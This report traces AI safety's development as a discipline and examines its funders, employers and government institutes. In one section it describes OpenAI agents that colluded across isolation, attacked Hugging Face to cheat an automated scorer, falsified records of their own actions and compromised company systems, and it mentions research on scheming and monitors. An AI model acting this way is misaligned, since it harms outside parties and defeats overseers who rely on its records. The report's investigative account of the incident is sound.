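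That share is probably too low. Someone at Berkeley's centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to any organisation with "safety" in its name. Chinese groups were also largely missing. But a researcher at a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The figure is best taken as the size of the field's own organisations.

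A second measure comes from the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. From the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, a language model identified those about AI safety and separated them from papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
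| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The growth is too large to be a classification error, but some of it may come from authors relabeling their work. Once safety became fashionable, they had a reason to mention it in their abstracts, and the model classified papers from titles and abstracts alone.

Of the nine safety papers in 2019, five named a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did so, about 16 percent. The search used a fixed list of names and will have missed some connections, but the field's own institutions are clearly publishing more each year, while most of the new papers come from people with no visible tie to them. Of these institutions, MATS led the most papers over the whole period,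 with 48, ahead of Google DeepMind with 42. DeepMind employees co-wrote 107 papers.

### A journal

AI safety had conference papers, preprints and forum posts, but no journal. In 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its first editors and began inviting selected authors to submit, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values.

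Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who looks for mathematical guarantees about safe agents; and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The seven advisers include Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on OpenAI's safety team. Several of the editors and advisers therefore work, or have worked, at companies whose systems the journal's authors may study. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but one may take on the job of hearing complaints against editors.

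The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more, and NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, provides in-kind support. The journal belongs for now to a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence and is expected to become independent.

The journal's most unusual plan is to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $600 for delivering a sound report on a 20-page paper a week early. An excellent report delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses that appears beside the paper's own abstract. Reviewers stay anonymous during review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper.

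The organisers tried reviewer abstracts at a 2025 conference and found little of the conflict with authors they had feared. They had not yet paid those reviewers or asked them about the scheme, so the trial could not show whether money improves reviews. They also warned that editors might favour friends and that other academics might see the payments as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Many government employees could not accept a fee.

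The editors want results whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or an argument precise enough to be shown wrong. They will reject most new benchmarks without review, along with reports of findings about the internals of a single model. They welcome moral philosophy but are unlikely for now to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI.

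The Hastings Center had a journal within two years of being founded, and it was open to lawyers, doctors and theologians as much as to philosophers. The Alignment Journal arrived 26 years after MIRI started and is much narrower. An author who wants to argue that companies should not build superintelligent AI at all will probably have to publish elsewhere, because the journal's stated aim is to help with the challenges of designing it. But the editors do ask for impossibility results, and a proof that nobody can make a certain kind of system safe would be a strong reason not to build it. Bioethics commissions, which worked with principles of consent and fairness, had no equivalent of such a proof.

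### Degrees, chairs and departments

Britain has gone furthest with doctorates. University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* describes the university's doctoral programme as the country's first wholly dedicated to the safety of AI. Its first students were due to start in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports safety research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, pays for it. The programme is open to graduates in law, philosophy, sociology and economics as well as computer science, and teaches programming to those who need it, according to University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. More than thirty partner companies, regulators, charities and government bodies supply data and placements, and some expect to hire the graduates.

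King's College London and Imperial College London have a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI. It focuses on symbolic methods, in which a system reasons with explicit rules that people can read and check (UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*). Most of the best-known recent AI systems do not work this way. A student at either centre could write a thesis on the dangers that worried Yudkowsky, but neither was designed around them.

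Master's degrees are just starting to appear. The University of Florida is developing a two-year degree, which University of Florida's *Education* calls the first interdisciplinary master's programme in AI safety. Students will earn three certificates, in technology and society, safe AI, and governance, and then complete a project with industry. Oxford plans a one-year master's in law, governance and AI, expected to begin in 2027–28 (University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*). It also taught a five-day course in October 2025 with guest lecturers from Google DeepMind and several universities (University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025)).

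No university appears to have a permanent chair or a department of AI safety. The closest to a chair is the O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI at the University of Waterloo in Canada, which Amir-Hossein Karimi took up in September 2025 for five years, with $100,000 a year for research. It is an "updated" version of an existing chair, according to University of Waterloo's *New O'Donovan Chair to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025). The University at Buffalo has a Department of AI and Society, which New York State started with $5 million, but its seven degrees combine AI with subjects such as linguistics and economics, and none is in safety (University at Buffalo (2026)). Professors such as Hadfield-Menell run alignment groups from ordinary posts in computer science, much as the first bioethicists worked from philosophy and religion departments.

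Centres are multiplying faster than teaching posts, as they did in bioethics. In November 2026 New York opened one at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently. It will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state, with two computer scientists from Cornell Tech and Columbia as interim directors (SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026)).

AI safety is furthest behind bioethics in required teaching. The University of Chicago's new master's in applied AI, whose first students arrive in autumn 2027, will require four core courses, including one on AI security, safety and governance (*UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI*, 2026). Nobody seems to have surveyed computer science departments as researchers surveyed medical schools in 1972, so the current level of teaching is unknown. There are textbooks, such as *Introduction to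 AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. But a textbook becomes standard when many teachers have to choose one, as Beauchamp and Childress's did once medical schools made ethics compulsory. Medical schools also had a national association that could set goals for all of them. Computer science has weaker accreditation, and programmers need no licence, so each department will decide for itself whether to require AI safety.

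### What counts as AI safety

Universities that create AI safety degrees have to decide what to teach, and researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By this definition, a study of biased hiring software or stolen personal data is AI safety research.

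They think most researchers would accept the definition if asked but do not follow it. Researchers tend to reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, or to treat safety as a branch of engineering. They use conceptual engineering, which asks both how people use a term and what it ought to mean, given the purposes it serves. They argue that the boundary of a discipline determines what its members read, who collaborates with whom, and whom politicians consult as experts. A broad definition would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits and would bring researchers on social harms into political discussions of AI safety.

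The main difficulty is that a discipline also needs work that all its members can judge. A specialist in privacy law and a mathematician who proves theorems about agents may both be reducing harm, but neither could referee the other's papers. The definition also doesn't settle which harms should be funded first, which is most of what the two camps argue about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a stronger case about political advice, where refereeing isn't needed and leaving out one kind of harm is a real loss.

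The argument resembles the one over the word "bioethics", which Georgetown narrowed to medicine and biological research. The Alignment Journal has a similarly narrow scope. The conference count also uses a narrow definition, with fairness in a separate class, and its figures would be considerably higher under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

AI ethics has become an academic field more quickly than AI safety. It has had two regular peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, and Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported that Cambridge planned to admit the degree's first students in October 2021. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the two fields, using all 1,770 papers from the two conferences to represent AI ethics. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its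 own, so its 1,780 papers came from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and various individuals.

Computer analysis of the titles and abstracts, followed by classification by hand, showed that AI ethics papers concentrated on injustice and harms that have already happened, while AI safety papers concentrated on risks that more capable systems might bring. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, results that can't be reproduced, and weak governance. The contrast may partly reflect how the samples were chosen, since one consists of papers accepted by two conferences and the other largely of work produced by particular employers. The overlap may also be smaller than it looks, because "transparency" can mean telling a rejected applicant how a decision was made or working out what happens inside a neural network, and an abstract does not always make clear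 which.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the camps deal with each other. Some people try to discredit the other side, and some refuse to engage with it. Others coexist politely, sharing conferences and committees but talking past one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this leads each field to rediscover what the other already knows. They recommend the fourth approach, which is to work jointly on problems both sides share while acknowledging the remaining disagreements. An interdisciplinary degree like Florida's, with one certificate on society and another on safe AI, could lead to either polite coexistence or joint work, depending on whether anyone makes the students connect the two subjects.

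### Should it become a discipline?

The first argument for making AI safety a discipline is that its work needs more scrutiny. The field is small, and its members often work, live and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw more meaning in the animals' signs than was there. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, reinvent existing methods because they do not read or publish in the usual places.

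Company researchers must also get their papers through a corporate review that university professors don't face. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, mostly for how they would look. A former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its drawbacks. Both sources are unnamed, and they describe only one company.

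Peer review might not supply the missing scrutiny. Reviewing for machine learning conferences is unpaid and tedious, and ICML has condemned reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers for careful reading, although it will let them use AI as they like.

The argument about trust is weaker. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the great majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and attributes that confidence to peer review, credentials and long training. The survey does not show that these cause the confidence. Bioethicists won the attention of judges and congressional committees in the 1970s, when almost none of them had a degree in bioethics.

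A third argument is that universities contain most of the world's researchers. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argued that academia is how people "tell knowledge from quackery", and that the field needed experts more than volunteers. One commenter replied that persuading professors to work on AI safety is plainly good, but that it does not follow that someone already at a non-profit would do better as a graduate student. The conference figures support the reply. Hundreds of researchers without ties to the field's organisations took up safety in a few years without needing a department of AI safety.

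The usual objection to doing AI safety in universities is that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. The objection is weak against a journal, because authors can post a preprint on the day they finish, and the Alignment Journal requires them to. It is much stronger against a doctorate, because a student who starts in 2026 and expects decisive events before 2030 has little reason to spend those years on a thesis. People who expect slower progress can reasonably decide otherwise, so much of the disagreement over universities is about how soon those events will come.

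Access is harder to fix. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, and developers keep the best models closed. Krueger says many researchers feel that their work is less relevant without such access, although some company employees report having little more of it than academics do. New York's centre will use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project, which helps with the chips but doesn't give researchers access to companies' unreleased models. Access was easier for early bioethicists, because a theologian could be invited onto a ward and see what the doctors saw.

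Critics of the forum post argued that universities steer researchers away from the hardest problems, because professors must publish and so choose problems they can study on current systems and finish in a year. Others predicted in 2023 that academics would prefer interpretability and robustness (a system's resistance to deliberate attack). Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences up to 2026, 657 are about interpretability and 298 about robustness. Only 27 are about the theory of agents, and 9 about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely when it may be working against its users.

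The prediction was right about what appears at conferences, though it is hard to say how much universities are to blame. Conferences may reject unusual work, and people in non-profits may not submit it. Research fashions also come from outside universities. Hendrycks has attributed the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability to Anthropic's leaders and to the grant-makers associated with them. A 2024 paper by Saphra and a colleague explained it by students' need for advisers, funders' need for people to fund, and free pizza. Daniel Callahan partly blamed funding for a similar narrowing in bioethics.

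One critic also suspected that a university given an endowed chair in safety would spend the money on its professors' existing work under a new title. Waterloo did rename a chair, but Karimi's laboratory already worked on safe and reliable decision-making, so the new title describes his work. The better test will come when such a chair falls vacant and the university must choose between a safety researcher and a stronger candidate in another area of AI.

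### What a qualification would certify

A doctorate normally certifies that its holder can carry out research, from the question to the finished result, but a finished result is now weaker evidence of that ability. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors use language models as freely as reviewers may, because its organisers think adapting to the technology is wiser than trying to enforce a ban. Authors remain responsible for what they submit. Readers can judge whether such a paper's result is correct, but not how much of the work its author could have done alone.

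Choosing the problem is a separate skill, and one reply in the discussion of the post *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested that anyone who could break the subject down into useful smaller problems might already have done the hardest part. The post's author doubted that the field had any way to spot good researchers, and thought universities could sometimes help. Another reply said that work tests and interviews by the field's own experts identify good researchers well enough, but that the few people who can run them are very busy.

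Judgement about what to work on therefore seems most worth certifying, at least for now, but it is also the hardest skill to examine. Researchers disagree about which problems matter, so an examiner who fails a candidate for choosing badly may be wrong. Hospital ethics has the same problem, since its written examination can test whether a consultant knows the law but not whether she gives a family good advice.

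A written examination would suit AI safety even less, since it would mostly test knowledge that an AI system can supply. York's 80,000-word thesis is better evidence of what a student can do, provided the supervisor has watched the student choose the problem and drop the approaches that failed. MATS offers a shorter form of supervised research. Both depend on experienced researchers with time to supervise. The forum post, written by someone who wanted AI safety to become an academic field, suggested that the shortage of such people might be the field's main bottleneck.

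## Money, employers and political backing in AI safety, 2014 to 2026

When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board. Google never published the members' names, whereas biotechnology companies had at least disclosed which theologians and philosophers advised them.

Much of the early money for AI safety came from people who were building AI or soon would be. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. AI safety's donors have hardly ever been clearly separate from the industry it studies, whereas the Hastings Center had existed for about thirty years before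 its dependence on company gifts became an issue.

### Who pays

The table gives estimates of what the largest funders spent on AI safety in 2025 and may spend in 2026. The estimates come mostly from public grant lists and announcements, and some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
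| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The forecasts are shaky. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, got its figure by doubling what it reported for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion across everything it supports. Its programme on "AI resilience", led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI as well as model safety.

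Coefficient's $1 billion looks too high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, and about half of that will go to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would leave almost nothing for animal welfare or scientific research, which Coefficient also funds. The 2025 figure is uncertain too. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, counted just over $205 million in grants for "navigating transformative AI" over nearly two years from January 2024. That count and the 2025 figure probably include different grants.

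On these estimates, Coefficient provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote early that year that many AI safety organisations got around 80 percent of their budgets from it. Most of the money came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures, so their preferences have a large effect on what gets funded. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work and organisation, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups close to the LessWrong forum such as MIRI.

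AI safety funding may be becoming less concentrated. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. Based on the forecasts in the table, Coefficient's share of AI safety money would fall below 60 percent in 2026, and further if its own forecast is too high. Coefficient has also published an appeal for more funders, asking them to correct its blind spots.

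But new funders are not necessarily independent of the AI industry. Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences, and the Center is now Macroscopic Ventures. So four of the six funders in the table either invested early in Anthropic or get money from someone who did, and a fifth owes its wealth to OpenAI. Some of these four investors may have sold their shares since. They worried about AI before they invested, so they are unlikely to be funding safety research to protect the investment.

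### The companies' own fund

AI companies also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that more than $5 million had gone to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Toronto received one to study how sanctions might regulate groups of AI systems.

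The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, which removed the intermediary between the companies and the researchers. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent technical bottlenecks. Nobody has shown that the companies steered a grant, and the fund is tiny compared with Coefficient's. But a researcher who wanted to study whether a company should train a more powerful model would have no obvious place to apply for funding.

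Some recipients argue that having several funders makes them more independent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) makes this argument for FAR.AI, a research non-profit with five principal supporters. Four of them are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the AI Safety Fund, which also received money from Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI is safer than a group with one funder, because no single donor could close it by leaving. But a fall in the value of AI companies, or a change of opinion among a few people who know each other, might affect most of its supporters at once.

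### What a stock-market listing does

Shares in a private company are hard to turn into donations because staff can usually sell them only when the company arranges it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. Once a company is listed, its shares have a public price, and after a waiting period their owners can sell them to anyone or give them to a charity.

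Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the value of that pledge almost tripled in nine months as the company's valuation rose. The pledge was worth about $38 billion at the February valuation. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). At the offer price it was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

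Much of this money may arrive slowly or never. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, but many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company also matches some employees' donations by up to three to one. Donors may prefer causes such as malaria or animal welfare, which attract many people in effective altruism.

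Anthropic plans a separate fund with 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer valuation. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set level. Anthropic will own the fund outright and says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political gifts. It gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and says that research relevant to AI safety mostly stays inside the company. Little of the fund may therefore reach Anthropic's outside critics.

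Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. OpenAI had still not gone public by early December, and the valuation it was seeking from private investors had fallen to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

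The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If an AI disaster caused share prices to fall, the money for investigating it would shrink when it was most needed. This is still a forecast, since most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares. But AI safety has already been through the collapse of one funder. The Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large grants in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, leaving people without money they had counted on, and its bankruptcy estate demanded some grants back. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so gifts funded by its shares are unlikely to be reclaimed in this way, even if the shares lose much of their value.

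The other worry is that donors will choose agreeable recipients. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups running tests that feed into Anthropic's safety policy will do well, while groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, will not. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money to serve Anthropic's interests. Elmore is not a neutral witness, because her group was turned down. A funder might also reject PauseAI because it thinks protests do not work, though the result for the field would be much the same.

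Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of the company's safety policy in early 2026, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

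Recipients have different policies on money from AI companies. The evaluator METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, takes money from large AI companies. The news site Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI on gifts from AI company staff. Transformer has an interest here too, because its publisher has received money from Coefficient and from Longview, which could also benefit from Anthropic's donors. The publisher refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees, and Transformer's article still criticises Coefficient's outsized influence on AI safety research.

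### From Coefficient to OpenAI's offices

Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control, is an example of these connections. Open Philanthropy made four grants to it, totalling $9.42 million, when it was new. In November 2025 Coefficient gave it another $36.6 million. Berger told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

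In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, some of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

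OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked as a METR contractor alongside METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credits from the company, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed the company's analysis.

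OpenAI had no control over Redwood's budget, so it could not do what Eli Lilly had done to the Hastings Center. Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so he might have gained from a report that damaged OpenAI. Coefficient also exchanges information with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of Coefficient's senior staff, and Cotra used to work for Open Philanthropy. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He was defending his own organisation, but the public record does not show that Coefficient influenced the investigation.

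*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contained much that was embarrassing for OpenAI. It described agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions, and reported successful, small-scale fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. Cotra then called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

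OpenAI influenced the investigation by choosing the investigators and agreeing the questions with them. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but they were not asked to judge whether OpenAI's managers had been careless, and six days may have been too short for that anyway. A company that wants to avoid blame gains more from limiting the questions than from having a friend among a reviewer's donors.

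### What employers can stop

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they study, and an earlier case in AI ethics shows the risk of depending on a company. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the appointment of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, which showed that its staff could influence the company but also that the company could abolish its advisers when they became inconvenient.

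Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, including their environmental harm and the biases they learn from training data. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and was submitted too late for internal review. Thousands of employees and academics signed a protest.

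Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had told some researchers to strike a positive tone. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. The paper came out the next month and became one of the most cited works on language models.

Google failed to suppress the paper, but the public fight over it may have discouraged others that outsiders never heard about. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Researchers who expect a refusal may never start a project, leaving no refusal on record. This is one anonymous account, but it describes the same process Elliott saw in bioethics, where administrators could guess what would upset a donor.

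OpenAI has also broken up safety teams. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That October OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time to work independently. Moving safety work into other teams could make it more useful to engineers, but it can also leave nobody whose job is to challenge their decisions.

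Money makes it harder for employees to speak out after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company dropped the threat. Share prices have risen a great deal since then, and staff with large holdings have a reason to protect the company's reputation even when no contract requires it.

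Universities struggle to offer an alternative to jobs at AI companies. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. This exaggerates the gap because it compares students with experienced employees, but promising graduates do face a choice between a stipend and a company salary.

People also often move between companies, evaluators, funders and government. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, then became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, moved from Coefficient to METR, whose founder came from a frontier developer. Bioethicists also had overlapping roles. Tom Beauchamp, for example, wrote both the government's report and the standard textbook. But they did not usually come from the laboratories they judged. Former insiders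 know where to look and have skills that few other people have, but they may find it hard to suspect old colleagues or upset a future employer.

Movement between companies has helped critics too. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so publicly criticising one employer did not end his career. But he had only a few companies to choose from, and would have had much more trouble if he had criticised them all. Jacob Coxon criticised two of them in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

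### Two institutes change their names

Governments could pay for scrutiny of AI without depending on shares in AI companies or on the companies' goodwill. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Their staff tested new models, usually under voluntary agreements with the developers, and neither institute had the power to stop a model's release.

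In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security". The centre was to develop voluntary standards, assess the risks of American and foreign AI systems, and oppose what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

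The changes hurt AI ethics more than AI safety. The British government dropped bias by name, which was one of the main concerns of Gebru's team, whereas both institutes kept their work on weapons and hacking. In Britain, research on alignment has grown. The institute, usually known as UK AISI, started a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and raised the total to £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants. The programme is a small public alternative to Coefficient, but it is not entirely separate from the industry, since Anthropic and Amazon were among its first backers and OpenAI joined later.

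Both bodies were still working in late 2026, but Berger said that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He expects philanthropy to build up expertise that regulators can hire later. Governments do find it hard to match the companies' pay, though this view also suits him as a philanthropist. A new administration can also close the American centre or change its purpose, as it could with the bioethics commissions. Not having "safety" in its name may have helped the centre survive.

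The industry now gives political money as well. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such candidates by early 2026. The Hastings Center avoided lawsuits and campaigns so that both sides would keep talking to it. AI safety has become more involved in party politics than the Center was, and one of its main donors is an AI company.

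### A letter and a statement

People in AI safety publicly attack the AI companies, so money and jobs have not fully captured the field. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for outside limits on their employers' main project. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

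Some company leaders then moved towards the same position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it was proposing.

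The leaders' support makes the letter weaker evidence of staff independence. Staff took little risk by asking for something their chief executives would soon ask for too, and dismissing 1,100 people would have been difficult. The letter may also have made it easier for the executives to speak. Either way, it asked governments to act and did not accuse any one company.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, who had once told bioethicists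 to get out of the way. By November 24 the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

On the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that safety and rapid progress were among the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI to a car that could now go at 200 miles an hour, and said Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the time working out how to do it safely. His critics object that the company decides the speed for itself. Karnofsky defended the new policy by arguing that companies will do more to reduce risk if the measures don't slow them down. That is realistic about companies in a race, but it rules out slowing down, which is what the critics most want.

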